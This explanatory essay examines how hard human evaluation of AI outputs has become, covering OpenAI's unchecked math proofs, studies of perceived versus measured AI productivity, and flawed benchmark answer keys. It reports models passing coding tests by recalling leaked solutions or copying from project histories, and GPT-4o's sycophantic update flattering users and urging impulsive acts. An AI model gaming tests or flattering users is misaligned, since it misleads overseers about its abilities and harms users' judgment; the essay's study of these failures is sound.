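### Mathematics as a queue

Research proofs can take so long to check that a shortage of evaluation shows up as a queue of unchecked proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the challenge's submissions properly and were already questioning some that had at first seemed credible.

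The queue grew much longer on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Even automated checking had grown more slowly than output since August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* provided such a proof for all ten of its results.

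If 42% of 372 results have a formal proof, about 216 don't. Checking those would take about 650 working days of expert time, assuming three days each, which is an invented but modest figure. Few people can judge any one of these results, so the work can't be given to whoever is free.

By the day after publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

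Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manuscripts mathematicians have since confirmed. A count would be hard to interpret because the manuscripts depend on one another. The sign error was in one paper, but two others used the faulty construction. The claimed solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. A reviewer can't confirm the solution without confirming those results too.

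Some attempts at checking end without a verdict, so a tally of proofs found right or wrong would leave them out. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

OpenAI gave some later results to experts it had chosen. On 26 October it announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists were holding it back until they were convinced it was correct. Another group was examining a result about the speed of algorithms. Its members warned that their participation did not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá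 inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians advised companies against choosing such experts in advance, partly because doing so lets a company borrow their reputation.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean removes the most laborious part of checking. A small program verifies that each step follows from the rules, and anyone can easily rerun it. Fatigue and the author's confidence don't affect the result. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement it checks expresses the original problem.

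Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their code defines "prime" to include all odd numbers. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so Lean would accept a short proof that has nothing to do with primes. Authors can also add unproved assumptions, called axioms, so reviewers need to check for them.

Checking the formal statement of a result may be far quicker than checking its proof. One of OpenAI's manuscripts is a 199-page argument about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick. Statements that need many new definitions take longer to check. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days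 after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A valid formal proof doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is right, either. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code proves a weaker estimate in Lemma 8.6 than the paper states. More generally, the code often requires stricter conditions on the functions involved.

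Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led that study, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can then concentrate on the formal statement. One who wants to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 has to check the paper's argument, and the formal proof doesn't shorten that work.

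### Measuring time without being misled

Evaluations can take longer for reasons unrelated to evaluators' ability. Outputs may be longer, like the pull requests whose median length grew by about three-quarters. A new interface slows people down at first, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that professionals review faster as they get used to a task. Paying evaluators per item can hide an increase entirely, and elapsed time includes hours when nobody is reading.

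Measuring time at a fixed accuracy avoids most of these problems. A developer takes outputs with gold labels, randomly assigns evaluators different time limits, and finds how many minutes they need to reach, say, 85% accuracy. In the opening example, that time rises from five minutes to 20. The developer can deal with the main confounds by comparing outputs of similar length, letting evaluators practice beforehand and paying them by the hour. If accuracy levels off below the target, as in the unfamiliar subject, the developer should report that no tested time was enough. The method requires gold labels, so it can't be used directly on outputs that nobody can yet judge.

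The share of "cannot tell" verdicts can be measured without gold labels, but evaluators must be able to give that verdict without losing money, which the program evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could not do. Comparisons should also offer "cannot tell" and "equally good" as separate options, which Meta's annotators for Llama 2 didn't have. A rising share is a useful warning, but a steady share is weak reassurance because people who have been fooled can feel sure of their verdicts, as the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues did.

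Evaluators can measure the size of the backlog before anyone reaches a verdict. Dividing the number of waiting items by the number checked each week gives the delay in weeks. If mathematicians checked four of the 216 unformalised results a week, they would need 54 weeks to clear them, and the queue would grow if more than four new ones arrived each week.

A backlog can also vanish because people approve items without reading them. Organisations therefore need to record what kind of check each item received: none, an automated review, a silent approval or a review with comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests without a reviewer's written comment rose from 61 to about 245 for every 100 pull requests the company had originally handled, while the overall delay fell.

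## Why do users' reports of benefit from AI differ from measured benefit?

When a programmer says that an AI assistant saved an hour, they imply that its code was good enough to justify the time spent prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. But the claim also depends on how long the work would have taken without AI. The programmer can only estimate that, because if they repeated the task without AI, they would already know how to do it.

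reported saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ estimated time without AI)

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with AI. Someone who thinks it would otherwise have taken 90 minutes will report a saving of 33%. If it would really have taken 50 minutes, AI made the task take 20% longer. The perception gap between reported and measured savings is then 53 percentage points.

Researchers can't observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. But if they randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, the two sets of tasks should be about equally hard on average, so the difference in average time shows the effect of AI.

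### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

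| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers' perception gap was therefore 39 percentage points. The measured times came from their own logs, yet they didn't notice the slowdown. It would have been hard to notice because each developer completed only about 15 tasks of varying size. Even the researchers had to adjust for the AI-allowed tasks being slightly harder by chance. Without that adjustment, the slowdown would have been 34%.

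The developers misjudged how much AI would help, but they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual durations at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

The developers could ignore AI on tasks that allowed it. Someone who knew exactly when AI would help and cared only about speed should have been no slower when AI was allowed than when it wasn't. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which could be a good reason to accept a slower tool but doesn't explain why they thought it was faster.

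Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for responses and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time getting and reading code that they didn't use.

### Which estimate is wrong?

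A developer could report a 20% saving because of either of two mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. The developer might remember the 119 minutes correctly but think the task would have taken about 149 without AI, or know that it would have taken 100 but think it took only 80 with AI. Becker and colleagues asked for an overall estimate at the end, which can't distinguish between these mistakes.

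Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at each estimate separately in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, using much simpler tasks. Their three studies had 2,691 participants and used GPT-4o. The tasks included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and summarising a short passage, and all took less than five minutes. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, randomly assigned to work alone or with AI.

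| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on the easier version of each task, AI added ten seconds. Writing a prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 37.6 seconds people spent on the response, even though 41% of prompts were copies of the instructions. Participants expected help from another person to save less time than AI, only about 11 seconds.

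People made a different mistake about effort. They correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI, but overestimated how much they would take without it. They expected AI to reduce effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62. AI made the tasks feel easier but barely made them faster, so anyone who judged speed by ease would report saving more time than they did. This may also have happened to the developers in METR's trial, although neither study tested it.

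The predictions in this study came before any work, so experience might have corrected them. In the third study, Yu and colleagues had some participants complete two tasks with AI and others complete two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

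That last result is weaker evidence than the measured times, because it depends on agreement with a single statement and participants generally still thought the easy tasks were faster to do alone. It suggests that brief use of AI doesn't correct the illusion and can strengthen it, but not that months of use would keep making it worse. The developers in METR's trial used AI for much longer, and their estimate of its benefit fell only from 24% to 20%.

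### Overrating the results

People can also misjudge the quality of the work they do with AI. In an early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants, mostly students, security-related programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, and 14 worked without AI. The table shows the share of answers the researchers judged secure.

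| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in C, gave mixed results. Yet on every task, participants with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. On the file task, participants who wrote insecure code with AI trusted the assistant more than twice as much as those who wrote secure code with it.

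The database task shows how such mistakes go unnoticed. The assistant often built a database command by joining pieces of text, including whatever the user had typed. The resulting code worked in ordinary use and would pass a test that only checks whether the record appears, but an attacker could type a command of their own and have the database run it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the unaided group had only 14 people. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience, the difference across all tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and no single task showed a significant difference once they corrected for multiple tests. Codex is also long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current assistants. The study is more useful as an example of confidence and quality moving in opposite directions. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues,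 approval rose but correctness did not.

A larger study found that people overestimated their test scores. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 participants answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly alone. The comparison scores without AI came from 3,543 people who answered the same questions in an earlier study.

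| | Participants' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Score with AI | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Score without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| Benefit from AI | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Participants overrated their score with AI by 3.5 points but overrated the benefit of AI by only about 1.4, because they also overrated how well they would have done alone. Some of the 3.5 points may therefore reflect ordinary overconfidence rather than a misjudgment of how much AI helped. The 1.4-point estimate is uncertain because the two groups might have differed in ability. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study of 452 participants, for which they recruited their own unaided group and paid people for accurate self-assessments.

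Participants also overrated the AI, estimating that GPT-4o alone would answer about 18 questions correctly, when it averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts. Their own average with its help was slightly below that, so on average they added nothing by checking its answers. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* explains that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often just copied in the question and accepted the answer. Participants were only a little more confident when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77), so their confidence was not much help in deciding which answers to recheck.

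Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores by more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

### From written code to released software

A user's report can be accurate about one stage of a job and still give the wrong impression of the whole. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes an MIT economist who has heard that developers now do in minutes what used to take a day. That may be true of writing code, but a company also has to test, review and release it.

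In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

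The first and last of these figures cover different tools. Eastwood notes that the researchers didn't estimate autonomous agents' effect on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. The rise in commits excluding those agents was 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% for releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by treating AI's output and human work as complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. If the two have equal weight, which is an invented simplification, then:

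output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, a 140% increase in code raises output by only 23% when human work stays the same. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%. Review is one kind of human work that limits output, as at the company studied by He and colleagues, where pull requests grew much faster than the pool of reviewers.

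In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people hadn't found them yet.

This study shows how a gap between perceived and measured benefit could arise if developers judge their productivity by the code they see themselves writing. It doesn't measure that gap, because the researchers didn't ask developers how much they thought AI had helped. Releases are also an imperfect measure of benefit. A release may contain more features or fewer bugs than before, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

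### Newer tools and a shrinking control group

The slowdown in METR's trial was not typical even of older tools. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 Google engineers finished a complex task in about 21% less time with AI, though with a wide margin of error. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those using an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, again with a wide margin of error (roughly 6% to 46%). The less experienced developers gained more, which may help explain the contrast with METR's trial, where developers knew their projects very well and slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with.

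Results like these show that AI can save time, but they don't show that users judge the saving accurately. Someone who saves 5% and reports 25% has a perception gap of 20 percentage points, even though AI did save them time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a task largely on their own. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

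| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

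A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40, saving 27% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks, the trial will find a saving of only about 13% on the remaining 70. A developer who reported saving 27% would be right about the full set of tasks but would seem to have overestimated the saving by a factor of two.

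For this reason, METR thinks that its new estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Better models make this plausible. But METR bases this judgment partly on conversations with the developers, and its first trial is a good reason to doubt developers' reports of their own speed. Refusing to work without AI isn't strong evidence that it saves time either. People may refuse because AI makes the work more pleasant, and many participants in the studies by Yu and colleagues chose AI for tasks on which it saved no time.

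The second trial can't show whether the perception gap has narrowed, because METR didn't report an average of the developers' own estimates to compare with these times. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does tasks the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

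### When time is the wrong measure

Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the 50 minutes it runs. The task took ten minutes of the developer's attention but an hour from start to finish. If it would have taken 40 minutes unaided, AI saved 75% of the time by the first measure and added 50% by the second. Some developers in METR's second trial said this made it hard to report their time.

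People may also use AI to do more or better work in the same time. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. The extra code may have included both useful additions and padding. In the second trial, some developers said that AI changed how much testing and documentation they did, or which tasks they attempted. If someone uses AI for a task they would never have attempted alone, comparing the time with and without AI misses most of the benefit.

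A user who says that AI helps a lot may be right even if measurements show no time saved, because the user may mean that the work took less effort or turned out better. Asking separately about time, effort and quality would show which the user means. It would also help to ask for separate estimates of the time with AI and the time without it, because the study by Yu and colleagues shows that people can get one right and the other badly wrong.

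### Misjudging time and missing errors

People who misjudge how much time AI saves them may still notice errors in its outputs. The developers in METR's first trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Becker and colleagues found the finished work similar in quality with and without AI. These developers may have judged the code well and misjudged only how long the work took. By contrast, participants in the studies by Perry and Fernandes often accepted outputs that were insecure or wrong.

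The perception gap can even disappear when users miss errors. In a hypothetical example, two people use AI for a task that would take either of them 60 minutes without it, and the output contains three errors.

| | Thorough user | Hasty user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and waiting | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Checking and correcting | 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total time | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
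| Reported saving | 20% | 67% |
| Measured saving | −17% | 67% |
| Errors left in the work | 0 | 3 |

The thorough user has a perception gap of 37 points, and the hasty user has none. An employer who looked only at time would conclude that the hasty user was both faster and a better judge of the tool. But if somebody later spends an hour repairing the three errors, the hasty user's task will have taken 80 minutes in total, a third longer than without AI.

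## What does it show when human-checked answer keys turn out to be wrong?

The answer keys that developers use to grade AI systems can also contain human errors. A key records earlier human verdicts about what counts as right, and other people have often checked it before release. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, reviewers can work out which is correct and calculate the overturn rate, the share of the earlier verdicts they reverse.

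### Why faulty keys matter most near the top

Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will match the key only on the other 95%, so it scores 95%, and all of its apparent errors are really errors in the key. For a less accurate model, let a be its true accuracy and e the share of wrong answers in the key. If the model is equally accurate on all the questions and never gives the same wrong answer as the key, then:

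score = a × (1 − e)

share of apparent errors that are correct answers = a × e ÷ (1 − a × (1 − e))

With e at 5%, this gives:

| True accuracy | Score | Apparent errors | Share of apparent errors that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 100% |

If reviewers checked only the disputed answers, their overturn rate would match the last column. That rate rises from 5% to 100% even though the key never changes, so a rising overturn rate may only mean that models have improved.

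Reviewers also need to check some undisputed answers to estimate how much of the whole key is wrong. Suppose a model disputes 100 of 1,000 answers and reviewers overturn 40 of them. If they then check a random 100 of the other 900 and overturn two, about 18 of the 900 are probably wrong. The estimated error rate for the whole key is then about 5.8%, far below the 40% for disputed answers.

### Two faulty coding tests

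In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix reported problems in open-source software, and automated tests serve as the answer key. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500 for the benchmark, which it released in August 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

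OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model kept failing, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500. If no model could pass any of the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

In 49 of the problems, the tests rejected working solutions that differed from the original in some unimportant detail. One set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for work that the description left out. For example, one developer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

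The reviewers in 2024 probably knew enough to notice such faults. But someone who reads the tests alongside the official solution can easily overlook an unexplained function name, because the official solution contains it. A model's failed attempt gives reviewers a concrete alternative they would otherwise have to imagine.

Models can also match a faulty key if they have seen it before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for. The parameter came from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of official fixes or problem descriptions. Auditors who check only the problems where a model disagrees with the key will miss faulty ones that the model has learned to pass.

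OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated by running code and inspecting the software. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, the count was 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). The engineers formed an initial judgment before seeing the automated analysis but could then use it, so the two counts are not fully independent.

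The engineers considered overly lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Lenient tests raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass, whereas overly strict tests lower them.

If the engineers are right, about 24.7% of tasks had other main faults, such as requirements missing from the instructions. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 75.3%, but the best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

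### FrontierMath and the errors a second review missed

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. When it launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

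Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, later said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12.

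If the early subsample was typical, its reviewers found only about one in eight of the faulty problems. The estimate is rough because Epoch added problems after the launch and the later review may have applied a stricter standard. But even Epoch's cautious assumption of a 10% error rate was less than a quarter of the rate eventually found.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary that cites no evidence for its account, says many were wrong signs, numbers off by one and mistakes in the code that checks answers. It also says GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of them. If this account is right, most mathematicians would recognize the errors once someone pointed them out, but finding one without help could still mean redoing a calculation that takes days.

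Correcting the errors raised all the models' scores but left their ranking similar. The faulty key had therefore misled people more about how capable the models were than about which was best. Using its 10% assumption, Epoch AI had estimated that another 20% of problems were probably too hard for current models. The errors found later were numerous enough to account for all of that 20%, though some may have affected problems that models had already solved.

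### How Humanity's Last Exam collected wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions by experts in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

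Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. The two figures may differ partly because a paper that contradicts an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong, since papers can be mistaken and can contradict one another.

Ríos links the high error rate to how the exam's creators selected questions, since they wanted ones that current models would fail. This favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail it. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys, and the creators keep only those that a model appears to fail. If the model answers 80% of the 900 sound questions correctly, 180 of them remain. If it never matches a wrong key, all 100 faulty questions remain too, so 36% of the exam is faulty. If the model instead answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, only 45 of them remain,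 and the faulty share rises to 69%.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, though careful reviewers could remove the faulty questions afterwards.

### Slips, ambiguity and the limits of checkers

An error in an answer key shows that its checkers have reached the limit of their ability only if competent checkers could not have seen it, even with care and enough time. Some errors, such as a number copied incorrectly, show carelessness or haste. If a question is ambiguous, the key and the model may both have defensible answers, and the disagreement is label variation.

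Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who produced a verified version of Humanity's Last Exam, mention ambiguous questions, incorrect answers and explanations that don't match the answers. These categories describe what is wrong with an item, but not whether its checkers missed the problem by mistake or because they weren't able to recognize it.

As with disagreements between evaluators, showing the original checkers each correction and the reasons for it would help explain why they missed the error. Checkers who see the mistake immediately probably overlooked it the first time. If they still can't tell which answer is right after as much time as they want, the question is probably too hard for them to judge.

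By this standard, most of the errors described here are weak evidence of a limit. Engineers could compare a test with its description, and many of the exam's reviewers had little time. FrontierMath's errors are harder to classify because people could confirm them but had missed most of them. They show that expert review was unreliable in practice, even if the same experts could have found the errors by reworking every problem.

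These audits are also unlikely to reveal the errors that would be the best evidence of a limit on human checking. People confirmed the faults in FrontierMath and the coding tests, so they must have been able to understand them. If a model gives a correct answer that no reviewer can follow, the reviewers may side with the key and leave the error in place. A low overturn rate is therefore reassuring only if the reviewers can recognize when the model is right.

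### Do laboratories gain from faulty keys?

AI companies have a reason to discredit tests that their models fail. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for faulty tests among problems that its model had trouble solving, so most of the faults it could find would excuse the model's failures. It didn't search in the same way for bad solutions that had passed.

But some of the findings were inconvenient for OpenAI. It had created SWE-bench Verified, and its audit showed that GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers. It later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and reported that the benchmark contained lenient tests, which had made models look better. Anyone can check the `get_annotation` example because the software and tests are public.

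FrontierMath is harder to check independently because only 12 of its problems are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had access to all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237. In those tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't show that access helped the model. After the corrections, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's models. But all developers benefit from higher scores, so similar rankings don't remove the conflict of interest.

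Auditors can reduce this bias by hiding which answer came from the model and which from the key. Checking undisputed answers also helps, because it can reveal mistakes that raised the model's score.

### How long the errors lasted

| Test | Time from release to audit or correction | How people found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Engineers reviewed problems that a model kept failing |
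| SWE-bench Pro | At least 8 months | An automated filter flagged tasks for AI agents and engineers to review |
| FrontierMath | 19 months | An AI-assisted review flagged problems for people to check |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 months | An AI agent and experts compared answers with published research |

The figure for SWE-bench Pro is a minimum based on the eight months OpenAI tracked scores. Publishing an audit doesn't repair the test. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions with its audit, but Xiao and colleagues published their version of Humanity's Last Exam 13 months after the original. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and didn't correct the benchmark.

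Future audits may be faster because, as OpenAI notes, better models can help find faults that were once impractical to look for. Until those faults are found, developers may base decisions on wrong scores. OpenAI included SWE-bench Verified in its work on tracking dangerous capabilities. In that work, a test that rejects correct solutions could make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

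## How much can be learned from errors found only after release?

People sometimes learn that an output they approved was wrong only after others have relied on it, as happened with the faulty benchmark answer keys. An organisation can judge its checking by how many such errors turn up. The escape rate expresses this as a share:

escape rate = errors found after release ÷ all errors found, before and after release

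A high escape rate shows that evaluators let through many errors that other people could find. A low rate is harder to interpret because it also depends on how long and how carefully people have looked since release.

### Why the latest figure is too low

Suppose a developer releases a new version every six months. Each version contains 100 errors, and evaluators find 60 of them before release. Every six months after that, users find half of the remaining errors: 20, then 10, then 5. On a single day, the developer calculates the escape rate for each version.

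| Time since release | Errors found before release | Errors found after release | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 60 | 35 | 37% |
| 12 months | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 6 months | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| None | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The evaluators missed 40% of the errors in every version. Evaluation seems to have improved steadily because errors in the newer versions have had less time to surface. All four figures are too low, and the latest is the furthest off.

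The same bias can hide a decline. If evaluators had caught only 50 of the errors in the six-month-old version, users would have found 25 of the other 50 by now. The escape rate would be 25/75, or 33%, still lower than the oldest version's 37%.

The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing versions at the same age. Six months after release, the version with weaker checking has a rate of 33%, compared with 25% for the others, but the developer has to wait those six months to see the difference.

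Better detection after release also raises the rate. If a new tool helped users find 36 of the 40 missed errors within six months instead of 20, the six-month rate would rise from 25% to 38%, even though the evaluators had done the same work.

The escape rate can also stay the same while errors become harder for both evaluators and users to find. Suppose evaluators catch only 30 of the 100 errors and users find only 10 of the other 70 within six months. The escape rate is 10/40, again 25%, but 60 errors remain undiscovered instead of 20.

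### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering and agreeing with them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

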